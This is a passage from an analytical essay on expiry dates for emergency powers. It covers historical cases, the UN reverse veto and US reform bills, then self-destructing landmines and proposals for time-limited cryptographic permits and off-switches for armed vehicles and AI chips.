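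President Emmanuel Macron's government ended the state of emergency on November 1, 2017, two days after he signed a law that made versions of several emergency powers available in ordinary times. The National Assembly had backed the law by 415 votes to 127. The authorities could still search homes, but only with a judge's approval. They could confine a suspect to a town, but no longer to a house. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events.

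Critics who objected that the emergency had become permanent were partly right. But the new powers were weaker, and officials could use most of them only against terrorism, so they could hardly have used this law to confine the climate activists. The main measures were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the date and then, in July 2021, made the measures permanent.

### Germany: the holder takes over the renewer

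On March 23, 1933, the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It allowed Adolf Hitler's cabinet to make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. Storm troopers surrounded the session, and the Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or abroad. The act was to expire on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's.

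On paper, Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was stricter than the Patriot Act. It needed a two-thirds majority to pass, and it would expire on a fixed date unless a separate body, the Reichstag, renewed it. But within four months Hitler's government had banned all other parties. In November 1933, voters received a single list of Nazis and their guests, who took all 661 seats. The Reichstag renewed the act in January 1937 and again in January 1939. In May 1943 Hitler continued it by his own decree, without a new end date. The Allies repealed it in September 1945, after Germany's defeat.

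Requiring a larger majority did not restrain a government that could choose who voted. A shorter expiry period might not have helped much either. If the Enabling Act had lasted only three months, it would have expired in late June 1933. On June 22, the government banned the Social Democrats, who had cast all 94 votes against the act. The most dangerous powers are therefore those that let the holder arrest, exclude or replace the people who will vote on renewal.

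### Raising the majority at each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. A government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and any later ones 80 percent. He reasoned that a country may need emergency powers right after an attack, but that keeping them should require growing support. He also wanted opposition members to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with access to the government's documents, so that those best placed to refuse an extension would have the evidence.

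South Africa had already adopted a milder version. Under section 37 of its 1996 constitution, a declaration of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and each later one needs 60 percent. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and its extensions are valid.

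The Assembly has 400 seats. If Ackerman's percentages also applied to all members, the numbers would be as follows.

| Vote | Needed under section 37 | Enough to refuse | Needed under Ackerman's plan | Enough to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 201 | 200 | 201 | 200 |
| Second | 240 | 161 | 240 | 161 |
| Third | 240 | 161 | 280 | 121 |
| Fourth and later | 240 | 161 | 320 | 81 |

Suppose 230 members support an emergency throughout. They win the first renewal vote with 29 votes to spare but fall ten short on the second, so under section 37 the emergency ends after 21 days plus three months, or about sixteen weeks. If every renewal needed only a simple majority, the same 230 members could keep the emergency going until the next election.

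The African National Congress, South Africa's largest party, won 230 seats in 2019 and at least 249 at each of the five previous elections. Before 2019, it could therefore have renewed an emergency repeatedly without any opposition votes. Ackerman's third step, which requires 280 votes, would have prevented this, although the party came within one seat of that number in 2004.

The drawback of a high threshold is that a small group can end a necessary state of emergency. At the top of Ackerman's scale, 81 members could do so while an invading army was still in the country, or could demand favors for their votes. A legislature could instead meet a lasting danger with ordinary laws, which need only a simple majority. These would cover most needs, but not measures that a constitution permits only during an emergency.

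A strict expiry rule on one power gives officials a reason to look for another with a looser rule. South Africa has never used section 37. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 law. After the first three months, a minister could extend it by a month at a time by publishing a notice, and ministers did so until April 2022. There was a good argument for this choice, because a state of disaster does not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights. It also meant two years of restrictions never needed 240 votes in the Assembly.

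### One vote at the United Nations

At the UN Security Council, a single country can have the power that Ackerman would give to 81 members. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, the five permanent members. Any of the five can veto a new mandate, and if a mandate has no end date, any of them can also veto the resolution needed to end it. The lawyer David Caron called this second power the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy.

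The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. Later in the decade France, Russia and China wanted to ease or lift them, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to do so. The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the Iraqi government.

The reverse veto also kept an authorization to use force in place. In November 1990 the Council allowed countries to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area. Iraq's army was out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. Twelve years later, the United States and Britain cited that resolution as a legal basis for invading Iraq, arguing that Iraq's breaches of the cease-fire terms had revived it. Many governments and international lawyers rejected this argument, but the rest of the Council could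 not have withdrawn the authorization if either country objected. An end date would have forced the two countries to ask for a new one.

When a UN Security Council mandate has an end date, one permanent member can end the mission by vetoing an extension, even if most members want it to continue. In February 1999, thirteen members voted to extend a small UN force that was meant to keep war from spreading into Macedonia, but China vetoed the extension. China said the situation had become stable, but most observers thought the reason was Macedonia's recent recognition of Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The force's mandate ended within days, about a month before NATO began bombing neighboring Yugoslavia. Russia also used a veto to end a UN observer mission in Georgia in June 2009.

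Where one country can block any decision, the default matters more than the facts, because a country that prefers the default can veto any change. To get around this, Caron suggested that the Council could include in a new mandate a procedure for ending it that isn't subject to the veto. A legislature that likes Ackerman's idea could make a similar compromise by requiring a 60 percent vote for every renewal, rather than raising the threshold each time.

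### Do deadlines lead to real review?

Research on expiry dates consists mostly of case studies from a few democracies. In a 2013 article, John Ip, a legal scholar in New Zealand, compared counterterrorism laws in several English-speaking countries and found that expiry dates had a mixed record. The clearest example of a legislature refusing to renew powers comes from Canada. After September 11, its parliament let police hold terrorism suspects briefly without charge and let judges compel people to testify, and it gave both powers a five-year limit. In February 2007, the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing them. The government wanted to renew them but held only a minority of the seats. A later government, with a majority, restored both powers in 2013.

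In 2005 Britain's parliament approved "control orders", which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. It renewed the power every year, usually after a short debate, until a new government replaced it with a milder version in 2011.

Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams (2012) studied Australia's counterterrorism laws and doubted that the expiry dates had worked as a safeguard, in part because some were ten years away. For example, in 2003 Australia's domestic intelligence agency gained the power to detain people for questioning. Parliament extended this power several times before repealing it in 2020, although the agency had never used it to detain anyone. A serious review would probably have found little evidence that the power was needed.

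These studies cover few laws, and scholars tend to choose famous ones, which governments fight hardest to keep. Counting renewals can also mislead, since a legislature may review a power carefully and renew it because it still seems necessary. With those caveats, powers ended in Canada in 2007 and Egypt in 2012 when people outside the holder's party controlled the vote. By contrast, a leak triggered the American lapse of 2015, and an unpopular appointment triggered the one in 2026. The studies give little reason to think that an expiry date alone makes a loyal majority scrutinize its own government more closely.

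### Do expiry dates make extreme powers easier to pass?

An expiry date can help pass a law that would otherwise fail, because a legislator who doubts a harsh power may accept it for six months. In November 1974, Irish Republican Army bombs killed 21 people in two pubs in Birmingham, England. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from living in Great Britain. Home Secretary Roy Jenkins called the powers "draconian" and gave them a six-month limit. Parliament kept renewing or rewriting them until permanent legislation replaced them in 2001. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he didn't regret the act but would have been horrified to learn that it would still be law almost two decades later.

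Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel (2015) found that bills introduced in the US Congress in 2007 and 2008 were more likely to pass if they had a sunset clause. This fits the criticism that sunset clauses help bills pass, but doesn't prove it, because sponsors have the most reason to bargain over an end date when a bill is already close to passing. The clause may therefore be a sign that a bill was likely to pass as well as a reason it did.

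Defenders of sunset clauses reply that frightened legislatures pass harsh powers with or without an expiry date. The House approved the Patriot Act, which had expiry dates, by 357 to 66. Five weeks earlier it had approved the 2001 AUMF, which had none, almost unanimously. The AUMF did not need a sunset clause to pass, and leaving it out meant only that no later Congress had to vote on the wars fought under it.

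Which side is right about a particular law depends on whether it would have passed without an expiry date. If not, the sunset clause helped create a power that may never go away. If it would have passed as a permanent law, the clause gave opponents another chance to defeat it. Right after an attack, it seems much more likely that the law would have passed anyway. The criticism is stronger in calmer times, when a legislature is closely divided and a promise to revisit the question may win the last few votes.

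### Proposals to end American emergencies by default

Several bills would apply these lessons to the National Emergencies Act. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, describes the main changes in that bill and in the similar REPUBLIC Act. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, which Rep. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in June 2025, goes further.

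| Choice | Law today | ARTICLE ONE and REPUBLIC Acts | Cohen's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | One year | 30 days, then one year | 20 days on which Congress meets, then one year; at most five years in all |
| Default | Ends unless the president gives notice | Ends unless Congress approves | Ends unless Congress approves |
| Renewer | President | Congress | President and Congress |
| Majority | None to renew; two thirds of both houses to end it over a veto | Simple majority of both houses to renew | Simple majority of both houses to renew |
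| Evidence | A short notice | Report on reasons, expected length and actions; update every six months | Similar report; update every three months |

The bills would change all five choices, and the most important change is to who renews an emergency. Under either plan, a president would need a majority in both houses to keep an emergency going, rather than just enough senators to sustain a veto. If that rule had applied to Trump's border emergency in 2019, and House members had taken the same sides on approving it as they did on ending it, the emergency would have ended in about a month.

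Cohen's bill also deals with carry-over. A president could use emergency powers only to address the emergency he had declared, which would have raised doubts about using the September 11 emergency to relieve a shortage of pilots. He could not spend money on a project from which Congress had withheld funding, as it did with the border wall, or declare a new emergency over substantially the same circumstances after Congress had failed to approve the old one. Emergencies more than three years old would end two years after the bill became law. But a long recess would let the president act alone for longer, because the first 20 days count only when Congress is meeting.

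The largest gap is an exemption for economic sanctions. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, noted that the ARTICLE ONE Act would not apply to emergencies declared under IEEPA, the sanctions law, unless a president combined IEEPA with other emergency powers. The Act would therefore have applied to only three of the 34 emergencies then in force. Cohen's bill has a similar exemption, so the president could still renew the 1979 emergency over Iran without Congress's approval. But the exemption would not cover the September 2001 emergency, which presidents use to call up reservists.

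Congress might also approve emergencies by habit. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, expected Congress to approve most future declarations if the ARTICLE ONE Act passed, though presidents might declare fewer emergencies or end them sooner. Even routine approval would be an improvement, because members would have to go on record for each renewal, but it would not stop a president whose party reliably supported him.

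The idea has had support from both parties for years without becoming law. A Senate committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act in July 2019, when it had 18 Republican cosponsors. A later version passed House and Senate committees in December 2024 with one vote against it, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026). By May 2026, nobody had reintroduced that version or the REPUBLIC Act in the current Congress. Cohen's bill will expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress doesn't pass it first. Any new version would need the signature of a president whose power it would reduce, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

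## Could expiry be built into the machines?

An end date in a law works only if people stop using the power after that date. Engineers could instead build the date into the machine, so that it stops even if everyone has forgotten the order. For decades, armies have owned landmines that blow themselves up or stop working after a set time.

### Mines that switch themselves off

Laying an ordinary landmine authorizes the use of force with no expiry date. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set stricter rules for mines. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have a timer that detonates them and, as a back-up, an essential part, such as a battery, that runs down permanently. Hand-laid mines may lack these mechanisms only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch, and the soldiers must normally clear the mines before leaving.

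It also requires that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 1,000 of them, at least 900 must have blown up by day 30. If the other 100 remain, their batteries must run down and disable at least 99 of them by day 120. Each mechanism can be fairly ordinary, since a 10 percent failure rate followed by a 1 percent failure rate leaves 0.1 percent overall. The disabled mines still contain explosives, so someone has to clear them.

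For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the drafters tried to tie expiry to purpose. Where feasible, the back-up should disable each mine once the military reason for laying it has gone. That nearly defines a stale authorization, but a mine cannot detect when this happens. In practice, an engineer or a commander sets a limit in hours or days and hopes it matches how long the mine will serve its purpose.

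American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, cites the Pentagon's claim that the self-destruct mechanism worked 99.99 percent of the time, which implies about 12 duds. But it also cites a contractor that reported finding 1,977 duds while clearing one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait.

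Pentagon officials called the contractor's data unreliable, and they had some reason to, since the contractor counted 746 mines of one artillery-fired type when the military had reported firing only 432. But the Pentagon offered no figures of its own, and its program manager for mines had visited the site and judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate. According to the Army's 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 percent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct. That would mean 2,360 to 5,900 duds among 118,000 mines, so the contractor's overall count is plausible.

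The count doesn't show whether the mines met the 120-day limit, because a mine's battery may have died even if the mine failed to explode. The contractor's staff treated all of them as dangerous. Some thought they had seen such mines explode without any trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

The Pentagon's best evidence came from a proving ground, where testers set out almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years and found no live ones left at the end. Army manuals warned that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, so tests on prepared ground are probably a poor guide to the failure rate in a real war.

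### Current American policy on mines

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, in Arms Control Today, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced a more restrictive Biden-era mine policy on December 2, 2025. The Pentagon's interim policy (Department of War, 2025) no longer expressly limits where American forces may use self-destructing mines. Regional commanders can now approve their use in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterward. The policy still requires every American mine, including those laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up in case that fails.

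That makes the policy depend heavily on the timers. When the first Trump administration adopted a similar policy in 2020, officials said an anti-personnel mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of still being active after its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, fewer than one in 118,000 mines would remain active on average. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* objects that the United States last produced the mines in its stockpile in 1997, and that the failure rates of such old mines are unpredictable and often unknown. Hegseth did order continued checks of the stockpile, especially of the self-destruct and back-up mechanisms.

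He also asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, which would have been early March 2026. After images from a village near Shiraz appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked him on April 3 what the current policy was and how the military guards against mines that malfunction. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reported that US Central Command declined to comment and that Iranian state television had reported several deaths. What a weapon does when it expires matters as much as when it expires. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the self-destruct timer is itself a danger, because the mine can go off hours or days later next to someone who doesn't know it is there.

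Once one of these mines has landed, its time runs down whatever happens in the war. After the Gulf War, officers asked for scatterable mines they could turn on and off, so they could keep a minefield longer or open a lane for their own troops. Hegseth's interim policy allows the services to buy systems that commanders can activate remotely and deactivate when a threat subsides. Such a switch needs a rule for what happens if nobody sends a signal.

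### How a time-limited permit works

A time-limited permit is a digitally signed permission that a machine treats as void after a stated time unless it receives a new one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require an end date for standing orders, so permits would be a new requirement.

An office writes a short digital permit for each vehicle, listing its serial number, the area where it may operate, the targets it may engage, and a start and end time. The office's computer then combines the permit with a secret key to produce a digital signature. The vehicle stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If someone alters even one digit of the permit, the signature check fails and the vehicle rejects the permit.

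Before the vehicle unlocks its weapon, and every few seconds afterward, it checks the permit against its own serial number, position and clock. An attacker who can turn back the clock can keep an old permit valid. Satellite time signals are convenient, but an attacker can overpower them with false ones. Designers can instead use an internal clock that only runs forward, and make the vehicle treat the permit as expired if the clock loses power. A drift of a second or two a day hardly matters for a permit that lasts hours.

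To renew the permit, the office sends a new one with a later end time before the old one runs out. The office can send it by radio, by cable or on a memory card carried by a soldier, because the vehicle verifies the permit by its signature, however it arrives.

The office can also revoke a permit early by sending a signed cancellation. A vehicle that misses the cancellation still stops when the permit expires, so an obsolete order cannot outlast the permit.

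Finally, the designers have to decide what the vehicle does on expiry.

| On expiry, the vehicle | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stops where it is | Simple to build and check | May block a road or a door; an enemy may capture it; an aircraft can't do it |
| Returns to base with its weapon locked | Clears the streets | Needs a safe route, and plotters may hold the base |
| Observes only | Still warns nearby soldiers of an attack | Can go on recording citizens |

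For a fleet in a capital city, returning to base seems best, because a vehicle that stops across the entrance to a parliament still keeps the members out. At the front, soldiers would probably prefer a vehicle that keeps observing. The office could specify in each permit what the vehicle does when the permit expires.

A permit would also make some kinds of carry-over harder. Moving a vehicle to another city or widening its target class would require a newly signed permit. An officeholder's secret key could also expire, for example at noon on January 20, so that vehicles would reject a former president's signature as soon as his term ended. Somebody would then have to issue a key to his successor, and plotters would have a strong motive to control that person.

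A change of purpose is much harder to detect. If a president ordered vehicles guarding the Capitol to keep members of Congress out, the permit's place, hours and target class could all stay the same.

### Licenses for AI chips

Researchers have worked out similar schemes for the chips that train and run advanced AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses, issued as cryptographic keys, that each unlock a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new license. One aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful.

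*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips periodically request license renewals from a central authority, either digitally or through people who handle the request by hand. The authority could refuse on grounds of current risk or legal status, which would let governments halt large AI projects even after the chips had been delivered. The paper warns that someone might forge licenses.

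*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) is mainly concerned with tampering. The same team had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the software stored in a chip, because it was the fastest kind to introduce. The newer, more secure design would put thousands of separate "security blocks" into each chip. Each one would check for an up-to-date authorization and stop essential operations if it found none, so an attacker who defeated a single block would gain very little.

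These three are proposals, but they rely on familiar methods. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that defense products already widely use variants of such mechanisms, and that iPhones use one to block unauthorized apps.

The chip proposals suit the problem of a coup in one important way. Their designers assume that whoever has the machine may want to get around the limit and can spend months working on that in private. A president who controls a fleet is in the same position.

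The unit of measurement is less suitable for authorizations to use force. The first two proposals count computing work instead of hours, so nobody can extend a license by tampering with a clock. But a guard vehicle standing still at night does little computing. If its license covered 24 hours at full load and it ran at a tenth of that load on average, it could stay on duty for ten days. An authorization to use force should end on a date that legislators and soldiers can look up. Designers could add a limit on computing or on the number of shots, and end the license on that date or when a limit is reached, whichever comes first.

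A mistaken shutdown can also do more harm in a military vehicle than in a data center. A company loses money if a license fails to arrive at its data center, but soldiers may die if a vehicle guarding an outpost doesn't receive its permit.

### How long should a permit last?

Suppose an army has 1,000 armed vehicles with 24-hour permits and spreads the renewals evenly over the day, so that about 42 permits come up for renewal every hour. If a coup begins and the officials who sign the renewals stop signing, a quarter of the permits will have run out after six hours, leaving 750 vehicles with valid ones. In general, with N vehicles and permits that last T hours, N × (1 − t/T) vehicles still have valid permits t hours after the signing stops, and none do after T hours.

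| Time since renewals stopped | 24-hour permits | 6-hour permits | 2-hour permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 958 | 833 | 500 |
| 2½ hours | 896 | 583 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 875 | 500 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 750 | 0 | 0 |

In Seoul in 2024, lawmakers voted down martial law after roughly two and a half hours, and the president gave in after about six. On that schedule, a plotter whose vehicles needed 24-hour permits would still have had nine tenths of them during the vote, while two-hour permits would have left him with none.

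But with two-hour permits, a three-hour loss of communications would also disable the whole fleet, whether the cause was a storm, a software fault or an enemy's jamming. A vehicle can't distinguish a refused renewal from a lost one. If every vehicle follows the same rule, permits long enough to keep the fleet running through a breakdown would also keep it running for just as long after someone refused to renew them.

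Renewing early doesn't solve this problem. If each vehicle received a new 24-hour permit every 12 hours, it would always have at least 12 hours left, and a short breakdown wouldn't disable any vehicles. But all 1,000 vehicles would still be running six hours into a coup.

The table also makes staggered permits look better than they are, because a plotter doesn't need the whole fleet. If 50 vehicles are enough to hold a parliament, he could pick the 50 with the newest permits and keep them all running for 22 hours and 48 minutes on 24-hour permits, or 1 hour and 54 minutes on two-hour permits. The countdown also starts only when the signers realize what is happening. If the plotter passes off the operation as a security alert, they may go on renewing for hours.

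Short permits also require many renewals. A thousand vehicles with two-hour permits would need 12,000 a day, or about one every seven seconds, which is too fast for a person to think about each one. If the army renewed the permits in ten groups of 100, an officer would face one decision every twelve minutes and would probably be approving them by habit within a week.

Two permits would make more sense. A mission permit could last 90 days and depend on a legislative vote, and an operating permit could last a few hours and come from officers on duty. A vehicle would need both. The operating permit would protect against an overnight coup, and the officers would only have to notice that something had gone badly wrong. The mission permit would protect against a stale authorization, since whether the foreign threat still exists deserves a debate and doesn't change from hour to hour. The five choices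 that decide whether an expiry rule works in law, including who renews and what evidence they get, apply mainly to the mission permit.

### Who should sign?

An army under pressure to keep its robots running may automate renewal, with a server that issues a new permit to every robot that reports no fault. For the invented fleet of 3,000 robots that Congress authorized during a foreign threat, the server would issue about 2.2 million 24-hour permits in the two years after a peace agreement, without anyone deciding that the country still needed the fleet. The order would again continue by default, and only robots with a fault or a broken radio would lose their permits.

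Letting the holder alone renew the permits is hardly better. Expiry would still stop a thief or an enemy who had captured a vehicle, and it would end the mission of a forgotten fleet. But a president who commands the fleet and signs its permits could renew them as freely as presidents renew national emergencies.

Cryptographers can also divide a signing key among several offices so that, for example, any three of five can produce a valid signature together but no two can. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions a similar possibility for chips, where several parties would have to approve before anyone could use them.

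The number of signatures affects both protection and reliability. Suppose each office can be reached for 95 percent of renewals, and the offices miss renewals independently.

| Signatures needed | Offices that can block a renewal | Renewals missed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any three | About 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | Any two | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | More than 1 in 5 |

With twelve renewals a day, a rule requiring three of five offices to renew would fail by accident about once in ten weeks. Requiring all five would cause nearly three accidental failures a day and give every office a veto, like the one each permanent member of the UN Security Council has over extending a mandate.

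Requiring five signatures adds little protection if one person controls the signers. If the president can dismiss the defense secretary, the army chief and the attorney general, and each holds one of the five signing keys, he effectively controls a majority. An office adds protection only if the person it is meant to check can't replace its head before the next renewal.

That is a reason to give at least some keys to people outside the chain of command, such as a court or a legislative committee. In the United States this would meet legal resistance. A congressional committee that could withhold permits would have a power much like the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. A president could also object that the Constitution makes him commander in chief and that nobody else may switch off his forces.

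Congress would have a stronger case if it put the expiry date in the statute. It could authorize the fleet for 90 days and fund only vehicles with a lock that rejects any mission permit running past the date in the latest law. Extending the mission would then require a new act of Congress, and no committee would have to decide anything. Several military and civilian offices could keep control of the operating permits, which would answer part of the president's objection.

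### Jamming and battle

An enemy who knows that a fleet stops without renewals can easily disarm it by blocking them. Different rules for foreign and domestic areas would remove much of this danger. A vehicle in a distant war could have an operating permit lasting weeks, because it is too far away to threaten the parliament at home, while one in the capital could have a permit lasting two hours. Short permits are safer in the capital because a foreign army is less likely to jam signals there, the fleet can use buried cables as well as radio, and messengers could deliver new permits by hand. If the vehicles do stop, police or soldiers can take over.

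The vehicle would need a reliable way to tell which rule applies. If it relied on satellite signals alone, a plotter could send false ones so that a vehicle outside the parliament registered as being abroad. The signed permit should therefore specify the area it covers, and a vehicle that can't confirm its position should follow the stricter domestic rule. An army would have to get new permits for any vehicles it shipped home.

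This works badly for a country fighting an invasion, as Ukraine is, because the home territory is also the front and the enemy jams signals constantly. A legislature could approve long permits for named districts near the fighting and keep short ones in the capital. If the enemy reached the capital as well, the legislature would have to choose between risking the loss of the vehicles in battle and risking a coup.

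Even without jamming, a permit could run out in the middle of a fight. Designers can reduce the danger by having the vehicle warn nearby soldiers well in advance and letting it finish an engagement it has already started. They could also let a soldier extend the permit once, for a few hours, by turning a physical key in the vehicle.

A plotter could use that key too, but he would need willing soldiers standing next to the vehicles, where they could see whom they were being asked to keep out. If each soldier could extend only one vehicle's authorization, he would need 50 soldiers for 50 vehicles. The key would restore a little of the protection that reluctant soldiers gave lawmakers in Seoul, although a plotter might well find 50 people he could rely on.

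Mine designers faced a related choice between stopping too early and stopping too late. The Gulf War mines tested themselves on landing, and about 0.5 percent failed the test and blew up at once. The rest began to self-destruct at 80 percent of their set time, so a four-hour mine could go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. GAO also describes a test of the Volcano mine system in which 66 of 564 mines failed. The failures included 24 mines that never armed, 6 that went off early, 1 that went off late, and 1 dud that could still explode.

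Early failure protects civilians, but soldiers may stop trusting a weapon that unpredictably fails too early or too late. Some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass, partly because of duds. If permits often lapsed at the wrong moment, troops would demand a way to bypass them, and plotters could use the bypass too.

### Tampering and rival units

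Whoever controls a vehicle's software could delete the expiry check. Designers can make this harder by putting the check in a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism, as the coded lock on a nuclear weapon keeps its arming circuits off. They can also require the same shared signatures for a software update as for a permit, so that no single office can install a version without the check.

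Like the mines' back-up, the lock could also depend on a sealed battery that no one can recharge and that runs out after a year. No software update could extend the battery's life. The government would have to bring each vehicle in for a new lock, and outside inspectors could look for signs of tampering at the workshop.

A government that owns the vehicles could eventually defeat all of these safeguards. Suppose two technicians need four hours to replace a vehicle's lock with one that always permits use. Ten such pairs could convert 50 vehicles in 20 hours. A plotter improvising overnight wouldn't have time for that, but one who planned for a year, as Yoon may have done, easily would. Built-in expiry therefore protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against a long-planned one, unless inspectors whom the president can't dismiss keep checking the locks.

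Software also fails differently from mines. If one mine in a thousand keeps working, an army that laid 1,000 has one dangerous mine left. But a flaw in the permit software, or the theft of enough signing keys, could leave a whole fleet of 1,000 vehicles running. The treaty's figures therefore don't show how reliable a fleet would be.

Plotters could also exploit expiry by renewing the permits of their own vehicles and letting those of loyal units lapse. If renewal requires three signatures out of five, any three offices could do both. If it requires four, two captured offices could disarm the loyal units by withholding their signatures, but couldn't renew permits for their own side.

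The best answer is probably to issue one operating permit for all the armed vehicles within reach of the capital, whichever service owns them, so that the signers have to renew all of them or none. Plotters who blocked the renewal would lose their own vehicles within hours too, except any that soldiers extended by hand or technicians had altered. No permit should control the rifles of human soldiers and police, who would need them to deal with any vehicles still running.
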